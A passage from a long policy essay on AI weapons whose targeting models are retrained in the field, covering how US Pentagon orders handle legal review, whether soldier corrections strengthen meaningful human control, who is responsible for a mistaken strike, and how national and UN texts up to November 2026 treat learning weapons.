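Holland & Knight does not list legal review among those barriers. But the strategy also covers "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and American weapons reviews rest mainly on Pentagon policy. Read literally, that wording might let the board waive the reviews, though this would be an aggressive reading. A waiver would not release the United States from international humanitarian law, but troops would be using a weapon that nobody had checked against that law.

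The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. For systems that use AI, officials must also check performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. The benchmark rule is more useful for retraining, because a person cannot review a million new weights by reading them, as they could with new code. Harper describes rules on testing, security and records, but none on weapons reviews.

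Only one of these orders, on defence against drones, sets a time frame for legal review. The memorandum, dated 28 September, calls for lawyers to review counter-drone weapons, generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). Components must share completed reviews. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Where testing shows that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. Such approvals could suit a model that changes often.

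The 10 days begin only when the lawyer has the information, so the limit does not force anyone to review a weapon without test results. It could instead make submitting a complete set of results the quickest way to get an answer. Ten days is still too long for an update that troops need the next day. It is also unclear whether a gun with a retrained model still has the same "configuration".

The memorandum puts pressure on officials not to refuse approval. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and explain each denial in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. A corrected version dated 5 November requires them to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected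 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Neither article mentions a matching duty to record the risk of approving something too soon. Written reasons can help a careful official by putting a sound objection on file, but an official who must justify denials and not approvals has an incentive to approve.

The correction also changed how legal reviews move through the department. The September version gave a coordinating role to a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes. The November version removed that role, and completed reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The task force exists to get counter-drone weapons to troops quickly, so its legal adviser may face the same conflict as a brigade's lawyer.

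| Order | Purchasing | Testing | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test office cuts, May 2025 | No | Yes, fewer staff to oversee it | No |
| Small drones, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, colonels may test | Not mentioned |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, some requirements open to waiver | Not named, but possibly open to waiver |
| Mission software, September 2026 | Encourages reuse of software | Yes, benchmarks before and during use | None reported |
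| Counter-drone weapons, September and November 2026 | Faster approvals for use, more than buying | Yes, reuse of earlier results | Yes, generally within 10 days |

### How Britain and Australia organise review

Britain also reviews weapons centrally. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre did the work when the defence ministry described the process in 2016. Because Britain's threshold for a new review is so low, it could face a longer queue than the US Army if its forces began retraining weapons every night.

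Its brief "non-reviews", for equipment that needs no weapons review, suggest a way to manage that queue. If each full review took two eight-hour days, reviewing a brigade's 3,650 retrained models a year would take 58,400 hours, or roughly 34 lawyers working 1,700 hours a year. If a lawyer could settle each routine case in an hour, two or three lawyers could handle the routine cases, though difficult ones would take additional time. Central review could therefore work if most updates arrived with test results that made the decision easy.

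Australia's 2024 guide instead provides for continuing review of autonomous weapons. A lawyer who has followed a weapon for years knows its test history and earlier faults, and can judge a new version faster than someone unfamiliar with the weapon. But the lawyer remains responsible for that weapon while new ones keep arriving. The guide is recent, so it is too early to know whether Australia can find enough lawyers to do this during a war.

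If the AUKUS partners began sharing retrained models for armed drones, their drones could not all run the same version until every country's lawyers had finished reviewing it.

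## Does correcting a machine give people more control over it?

Supporters of field retraining can argue that it keeps soldiers in charge of their weapons. A crew that sees its weapon make a mistake can correct it that night instead of waiting months for an engineer. Whether this gives people more control depends on what control means, and there is no agreed definition.

### Meaningful human control and human judgment

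On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons reviews, thought the promise too vague. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, cited a 2011 Ministry of Defence note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the system could properly assess the rules on targeting.

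The group asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which would require at least:

- Information. The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects, and why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target.
- Action. A person has to take a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

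Article 36 (2015) said in a briefing for members of parliament that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

The 2013 paper also discusses automatic weapons that navies already use, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The argument that these weapons are lawful is that operators understand how the sensors work and control where and for how long the weapon is active. After field retraining, operators can still switch the weapon on and off, but what they know about its sensors may no longer be true.

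The United States sets a different standard in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon. Operators do not need constant control, so people can exercise much of their judgement beforehand, when they decide where to send the weapon, and how well they judge depends on how well they know the version they are sending.

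The Senate committee's draft defence act would keep the American wording and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require weapons to let people supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. These requirements cover control of a weapon in use, but not who may change what it has learned.

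### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn the phrase "meaningful human control" into conditions that designers could work to. They started from a theory that people are responsible for an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. They then extended this theory to actions that people carry out through machines.

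Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. Correct answers alone are not enough, because the system must also respond correctly if the facts change. Their example is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It did well on its pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

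The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of these people meets the condition, even though they mean no harm.

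A weapon can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the law, the weapon is under human control and the commander is culpable.

### What a correction adds

Suppose a sergeant's crew teaches its weapon to recognise tanks with tyres on them, and a second crew receives the update a few days later. Before the update, the weapon failed the tracking condition because the crews had good reason to stop the tanks, but the weapon did not respond once the enemy had changed how the tanks looked. The correction applies the sergeant's judgement to attacks the sergeant will never see, including some where jamming prevents anyone from sending the weapon instructions. The second crew also benefits without having to discover the disguise itself.

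The argument is stronger still when the correction protects civilians. Suppose a weapon that cannot learn mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier on 20 occasions, and its crew has a 95% chance of catching the mistake each time. The chance that the crew misses at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the weapon learns from the first correction, the crew may never face the other 19.

If nobody can correct a weapon, its users must either tolerate its mistakes or stop using it. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, require people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An off switch gives people real control, but a crew facing tanks may need the weapon too much to turn it off.

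Corrections can also help investigators trace a machine's behavior to a person. An update has a date, a set of pictures and a person who requested it. If the unit records these, investigators can question someone about the update more easily than about weights that a contractor's engineers tuned years earlier.

Correcting a weapon can make it respond more closely to one person's reasons and less closely to another's. After an ambush, a frightened sergeant might confirm every approaching pick-up truck as hostile. A weapon retrained on those confirmations would follow the sergeant's wishes but depart from the commander's rules of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can be under human control even when it follows its designers or lawmakers instead of its operator. An army therefore has to decide whose reasons should prevail before it can say that a correction improved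 control.

### What the teacher cannot see

The sergeant sees the correction but not the general rule that the model draws from it. The tracking condition covers the tanks the sergeant had in mind and also the objects that resemble them:

| Version of the model | Tank with tyres on it | Farm trailer loaded with tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Misses it | Leaves it alone |
| Updated, and has learned what a disguised tank looks like | Identifies it | Leaves it alone |
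| Updated, and has learned that tyres mean a tank | Identifies it | Identifies it as a tank |

The sergeant cannot tell the two updated models apart until a trailer appears. A model that relies on tyres has the same kind of flaw as the program that relied on snow.

The second crew knows even less than the sergeant, who at least remembers that the pictures came from a forest with no farms nearby. The crew learned in training that the weapon misses disguised tanks and leaves farm equipment alone, and both statements may now be false. The crew knows only that a new version arrived overnight, and it may be fighting among farms.

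The directive requires the services to periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand a weapon's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations". If a service reviewed its course once a year while a unit retrained its model every night, the course could be hundreds of versions out of date. A short note with each update on its purpose, the source of the pictures, and which answers had changed would help, though a crew that gets a note every morning may stop reading them.

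Out-of-date knowledge can make a crew less effective even when the weapon improves. Suppose a model misidentifies 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and all 100 are caked in mud. The crew knows this, checks every muddy vehicle through its own sights, and catches 90 of the mistakes, leaving 10. Retraining then halves the model's mistakes to 50, but they now involve clean, ordinary-looking vehicles. If the crew keeps checking only the muddy ones, all 50 mistakes get through, five times as many as before.

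Some soldiers may not know that they are training the machine. Tweedell (2022), in *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon*, describes research on improving target recognition for small arms through "opportunistic sensing", which collects training data from what soldiers already do, without giving them extra tasks or impairing their performance. This saves soldiers a lot of labelling, but actions can be ambiguous. A soldier who points a rifle at a doorway may have seen an enemy or may only be cautious. If the software treats both cases the same way, the weapon responds to the soldier's movements rather than their judgement.

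### Do people understand a machine better after teaching it?

There is little evidence that people learn how a machine works by teaching it, and some evidence suggests that teaching can give them false confidence.

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016), people taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. The robot gave spoken feedback after each movement they demonstrated. Five participants said this feedback made them believe the robot understood well, until it made mistakes. Four partly blamed themselves for its failures, for example because they thought they had skipped a move. A few questionnaire answers about a dance are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But a weapon that displays "correction saved" could mislead its crew in the same way, since the message confirms only that the machine received the correction.

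*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) describes a larger study, in which 26 staff and students at Monash University taught a robot by demonstration. The researchers measured the share of starting positions from which the robot could reach its goal, then divided it by the number of demonstrations to score how efficiently each person taught. They took a separate score after the first 20 demonstrations and asked participants to rate the statement "I understand what the robot learnt". On average, participants rated their own experience at 4.31 out of 7 for robotics and 4.27 for machine learning, which is probably higher than most gun crews would rate theirs.

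These measures cover how well people teach a machine and how well they think they understand the result. Control over a weapon depends more on whether people can predict what it will do, and they can be confident in a prediction that is wrong.

An army could easily test how well a crew predicts what its weapon will do. It could show the crew 100 pictures, ask which objects the weapon will identify as tanks, and compare the answers with the model's output. The crew would take the test before and after the update. If it predicted the old model correctly on 90 pictures and the new one on only 75, it would understand its weapon less well, even if the new model made fewer mistakes. The pictures would need to include many lookalikes, such as trailers. A second crew could take the same test with and without a note about the update, to see whether the note helps.

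The U.S. Army's 2020 project with the University of Texas aimed to give soldiers a robot's estimate of its confidence in each new skill. The Army's announcement described planned research and reported no trial with soldiers, so it provides no evidence that the estimate would help them make better choices.

Such an estimate is useful only if it is accurate in the situation the soldier faces. If a robot reports 90% confidence before each of 50 river crossings, it should succeed in about 45 of them. Rehearsals in a calm river might justify that figure for other calm rivers, but not for one in flood. Similarly, a targeting model that has learned to associate tyres with tanks could report 95% confidence that a trailer full of tyres is a tank. ARI, the US policy group, warns that a targeting model in unfamiliar surroundings will produce "confident outputs that are also wrong", and that neither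 the operator nor the system can flag them in real time. The high score might make the second crew more willing to approve an attack on the trailer.

### Who answers for what a sergeant taught?

Suppose the second crew's weapon attacks a trailer loaded with tyres and kills the farmer towing it. The sergeant who taught the weapon about tyres is in another brigade. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew, intended and could do. Punishing someone who lacked such control would be unfair, and prosecutors might also struggle to convict them. What can fairly be expected of each person therefore depends on what they could have known and changed.

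The sergeant should have given honest corrections, explained their purpose and recorded where the pictures came from. It would be unfair to expect the sergeant to foresee how the corrections would change a neural network's behaviour. The sergeant is more responsible if they deliberately mislabelled civilian vehicles or trained the weapon to do something that orders prohibited. Sergeants may also blame themselves too readily, as some of the dance teachers did, so investigators should not treat an apology as proof that the corrections caused the strike.

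Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. But pilots also have to rely on engineers and inspectors, who may be responsible for an accident if they failed to do their jobs. Designers must not make the pilot's check unduly difficult. A weapon's crew could similarly be expected to ask what an update changed and to try the weapon on a few familiar objects with its gun disabled. If nobody told the second crew about the update, it had no reason to do either.

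More could be expected of the commander, who decides whether to use the new version. A commander can ask for test results, keep the weapon away from farms, or have the crew approve every target for the first few days. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if they were incapable of driving safely, because they chose to drink. Likewise, a commander who had no chance to stop a particular strike may still be responsible for sending out a weapon that nobody had tested on civilian vehicles.

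Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A commander weighing all that can't also study a new model every night, and would need someone to provide a short, reliable account of what had changed.

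The developer knows better than anyone else involved that networks learn unexpected patterns from small sets of pictures. It is fair to expect the developer to build in the tests, the records and a way to restore the old version, and to prevent one crew's corrections from spreading to other crews unchecked. A warning in the manual would not be enough if the developer knew that crews could not act on it.

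The reviewer never saw the version that killed the farmer, so cannot be held responsible for its particular faults. But the reviewer approved a weapon that soldiers could retrain, and should have considered what they might train it to do and what tests each update had to pass. If the approval set no limits on retraining, the reviewer shares responsibility for the farmer's death.

These people might all have acted reasonably and still not met the tracing condition. The sergeant understood the lesson, the developer understood how networks fail, and the commander accepted responsibility for the attack, but no one person did all three. An army could fix this by naming one person for each update who has seen and understood the test results and signs for the update's release. That person would need the power to refuse, because otherwise signing would only determine who gets blamed.

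### Control over one attack and control over a weapon's whole life

The campaign group's phrase refers to control over individual attacks, which means that someone knows what the weapon is about to strike and can stop it. Controlling a weapon throughout its service life means deciding who may teach it, which lessons reach other units, and how to find and undo bad ones.

People can control a weapon's individual attacks without controlling how its model changes, and vice versa. A crew might approve every target while the model changes each night without supervision. Or a headquarters might test and approve every update to a weapon that then searches for and attacks targets for six hours without human approval. A correction usually comes too late to affect the attack that prompted it, but it can improve control over later attacks.

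ARI's main proposal is for Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision each time an autonomous weapon is about to use lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds might be enough for the second crew to notice that the supposed tank is a trailer. But the delay would not show the crew that the model had changed, or prevent the same mistake in other units.

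How much retraining matters depends partly on when people must exercise control over a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a dispute about this. Some writers, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Another, Roorda, argues that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. If a person decides on each attack, as Asaro requires, that person still has a chance to catch the retrained model's new mistakes. Under Roorda's approach, control depends almost entirely on how well the commander understands the weapon at launch, so an unexplained update weakens control much more.

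The two kinds of control can also conflict. Suppose the sergeant stops an attack on a tank because its crew is climbing out to surrender, which is what control over an attack is for. The recording shows an operator refusing to attack a tank, and a model trained on it may learn to ignore tanks of that type. A sergeant who knows this might hesitate to intervene. Designers could remove the conflict by adding a separate button for "stop, but do not learn from this."

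ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Field retraining is a partial exception, since crews can change what the weapon recognises. But they can't easily add a button, a record of who taught the weapon what, or enough storage to keep the version from before retraining.

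## What have governments said about weapons that learn in use?

Several governments have published texts on military AI that mention learning after fielding. Most of these texts cover machines that change themselves, but in nearly all publicly known cases, people retrain the model and load a fixed version. Some of the strictest-sounding wording would therefore not affect what armies do now.

### The US-led declaration

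The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it later that year. It lists commitments that states can endorse without being legally bound. The first version, which appears in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. It also called on states to monitor "self-learning or continuously updating" systems to make sure critical safety features had not degraded. The revised version kept this commitment.

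The phrase "continuously updating" is useful because it can cover both a model that a technician retrains every night and one that learns online. But the declaration commits states only to monitoring such systems and doesn't require another legal review for each new version. A state could endorse it and still let a drone retrain its own targeting in flight, as long as someone checked that features such as the abort command still worked. Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same phrase about safety features and leaves the same doubt about mistaken identifications.

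Other commitments in the declaration might restrain retraining more. States should give each military AI capability "explicit, well-defined uses", and a crew that gradually taught an anti-tank weapon to attack pick-up trucks might take it outside those uses. States should also use auditable data sources, but auditing is hard unless a unit records whose corrections it used for retraining. The declaration's text, as given in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, applies these measures at relevant stages throughout a system's life, including after it enters service.

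### China's five marks of an unacceptable weapon

In a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China (2022) listed five basic characteristics of unacceptable systems. The fifth, "evolution", is about learning in use. The table applies all five to an imaginary armed vehicle that hunts tanks, retrains its own targeting during a battle and has a working off switch:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Does the vehicle have it? |
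|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough payload to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Only if the crew never steps in |
| Impossibility for termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks for tanks |
| Evolution | It learns autonomously from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Possibly |

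The paper then refers to weapons "with all of the five" characteristics. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the vehicle's off switch is enough to exclude it from that class, whatever it learns. The class then contains only weapons that nobody can stop and that attack without regard to the target, which few armies would want.

China says the list is "not limited to" these five characteristics, so more could be added. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition makes the class of unacceptable weapons smaller and the rule less strict. Requiring only one characteristic would not work either, since lethality alone would make nearly every weapon unacceptable. A ban aimed at learning would have to specify a combination, such as evolution together with autonomy.

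The fifth characteristic would not cover most field retraining, even if it were applied on its own. When a technician fine-tunes a model overnight, the technician is teaching it, so the device is not learning autonomously. A model that learns to recognise tanks with tyres on them has also done what its crew expected, although attacking a farm trailer by mistake would fall outside those expectations.

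*China's position on autonomous weapons* argues that this definition sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. Chinese delegates interviewed for the article did not consider the definition narrow, because they thought technology was advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in countries such as the United States. Even if they are right, the definition would not cover a learning weapon that people can still switch off.

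### France and Britain

In 2021, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition also requires a weapon to meet two conditions together. The weapon must be able to change its own operating rules, particularly on engaging targets, beyond a framework that people have set, and it must be able to decide to act without any assessment by a human commander. The definition therefore does not cover a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules but waits for a commander to assess each situation, or one that keeps learning within a very broad framework.

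France took a similar position in 2022 in a joint paper with Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, the seven states proposed to outlaw weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and to regulate other autonomous weapons through human responsibility, appropriate control and measures to reduce risk. A retrained weapon would almost always belong to the second group, because someone collected the corrections and a commander sent the weapon out. The proposal would therefore affect field retraining mainly through the rules states wrote for that group.

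Britain's domestic rules are stricter than its position at the UN. They set a low threshold for a new legal review, and the defence ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, also require its organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. When diplomats discussed the outcome of the UN talks in September 2026, the British delegate welcomed the agreed report and asked for a new mandate to build on it, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By then the report no longer contained a clause on reviewing modified weapons.

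### The Red Cross committee on unpredictable weapons

The ICRC comes closest to ruling out weapons that learn targeting in use. In 2021 it called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In a later position paper, it applied similar reasoning to machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation.

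The ICRC's test depends on how well people can predict what a weapon will do, whether or not it learns in use. A gun turret could pass if it learns only how far ahead of a moving target to aim, within fixed limits. If a crew received a fixed model an hour ago with no test results, the weapon running it could fail. The test can therefore apply to offline retraining, unlike the Chinese and French definitions. Its weakness is the word "sufficiently", because an army and a court might disagree about how well a crew has to understand a recent update.

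The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add a rule that would also have limited retraining. Under the rule, autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The ICRC reasoned that other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it. A crew could therefore retrain its weapon to recognise disguised tanks, but not to target civilian vehicles that soldiers had borrowed, however accurate the new model was.

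### What the UN draft proposed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and requires its members to decide by consensus. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), dealt with learning in two places.

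The first clause asked states to ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This may not rule out all online learning of targeting. Suppose a commander sets three parameters: attack tanks, inside a ten-kilometre square, for two hours. During the mission, the weapon learns to classify trailers loaded with tyres as tanks. It will now attack different objects, although the wording of the parameters has not changed. Whether the clause applies depends on whether "tanks" means real tanks or whatever the model classifies as a tank.

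"Human intervention" is also unclear. If a tired operator presses a button to confirm each target, and the model trains on those confirmations, a person has intervened in some sense without knowing what the model learned. Offline retraining would be outside the clause altogether, since people choose the data and load the result. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at an online consultation in January 2026 noted that AI systems are continuously updated. A rule limited to changes a system makes to itself covers only some of those updates.

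The second clause was better suited to field retraining. It called for states to review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. It applied whether a technician or the weapon itself made the change. But as with the US Army's rule, someone would have to test each version first. The clause also did not specify who should conduct the review or whether the old version had to stay in use until the review was finished.

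Both clauses also used "should", which made them recommendations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition to the March session, asked states to turn the draft into a binding agreement and to make the section on reviews part of their legal obligations. The coalition also wanted to delete "significant" so that smaller modifications would need a review too. A unit that retrains every night would then need daily reviews.

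By June 2026 the first clause had become firmer. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes a version that barred letting an operating weapon's targets or mission parameters change substantially unless a person made or approved the change. Approval is a clearer requirement than intervention, and a confirmation button would probably not have been enough under this wording.

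The draft's definition left another gap. On the last day of the September session, the chair recorded an understanding about weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". According to an unofficial UN transcript, the phrase means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves. A drone that a crew sends against one enemy formation may therefore fall outside the UN text, however often engineers retrain its recognition model. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons, with a similar effect.

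### What states removed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft and found that the clauses on mission parameters and on reviewing modifications were gone, along with a limit on how many attacks a weapon could carry out by itself and a requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain what their weapons do.

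States also dropped a proposed prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. This could have affected retraining more than either clause on learning, because a commander who sent out an untested model would have struggled to show that anyone had anticipated its effects.

The magazine reports the arguments over this wording. Israel's delegation said that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, and that a weapon can be lawful even if no one can foresee its effects. The American delegation thought the prohibition duplicated another clause. Austria's delegation replied that the prohibition had long been in the text without objection and reflected existing law.

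Türkiye's delegation said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan's delegation agreed, but insisted that a weapon still had to be predictable. Both points are sound, since a state that cannot be certain how a weapon will behave can still refuse to use a version until its failure rate is low enough. According to the ICRC, the July draft required weapons to be only "adequately" predictable and reliable, so Türkiye was objecting to a stricter standard than the draft set.

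Some delegations said they did not know what terms such as "traceability" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and predictability as reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. In practice, meeting both for a retrained weapon would have required a record of which version was running and test results for that version.

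The Washington Post later reported, citing anonymous sources, that the deletions happened when American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the last 15 hours of talks (relayed in Yu, 2026, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*). According to a report on the same story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The deletions included a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike.

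Hours before the report's adoption, Türkiye's delegation explained how it understood the paragraphs on mission parameters and legal reviews. It said the first did not stop a weapon from acting by itself within parameters a person had already authorised. It read the second as requiring each state to carry out only the reviews its existing obligations demanded, and pointed out that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. So even if states had kept both paragraphs, Türkiye, at least, would have read them as adding no new duty.

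The deletions remove a first step towards agreement on when a retrained weapon counts as new, but they do not change Article 36 or any state's own rules. Austria told the September preparatory meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations", though it still wanted states to negotiate from the text. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should choose its own forms of human control.

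### Where the texts differ

The texts can be compared on three points that matter to a unit with a newly retrained targeting model:

| Text | Is online learning of targeting ruled out? | Does an update lead to a new review? | Who must approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | No, but states should keep testing and monitoring | No approver for updates |
| China, 2022 | Only in a weapon that has the other four characteristics too | Not part of the five characteristics | Not part of the five characteristics |
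| French ethics committee, 2021 | Only beyond a set framework, and without a commander's assessment | Not part of its definition | Not part of its definition |
| ICRC positions, 2021 and 2026 | Yes, if users cannot understand or predict the result | Yes, if learning alters how the weapon recognises or engages targets | Each state decides |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Only significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention | Yes, if the impact is significant | Not specified |
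| UN final report, September 2026, as Hankyoreh 21 describes it | No, the clause is gone | No, the clause is gone | Not specified |

The last column has the fewest entries. None of these texts names an official who must approve a retrained model, whereas Directive 3000.09 does so for autonomous weapons that have changed substantially. Without a named official, a state can say that its weapons are under human control even if no specific person has looked at the latest version.

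Ukraine's developers could keep retraining models in the rear and sending new versions to the front under nearly all of this wording. The main exceptions are the ICRC's position and the deleted clause on modifications, which would both call for a review of some of those versions.

### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, states settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They also dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

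The experts have two years to draw up this instrument, and states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the decision as opening a path to an agreement, but noted that the United States and Russia were reluctant. Løvold is more pessimistic and argues that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

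The experts could restore the clauses on learning and modification, but any state could block them again. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could include them without American or Russian consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. In the meantime, a unit that retrains its model every night would produce about 730 versions in two years, and its own government would decide which versions needed legal review.
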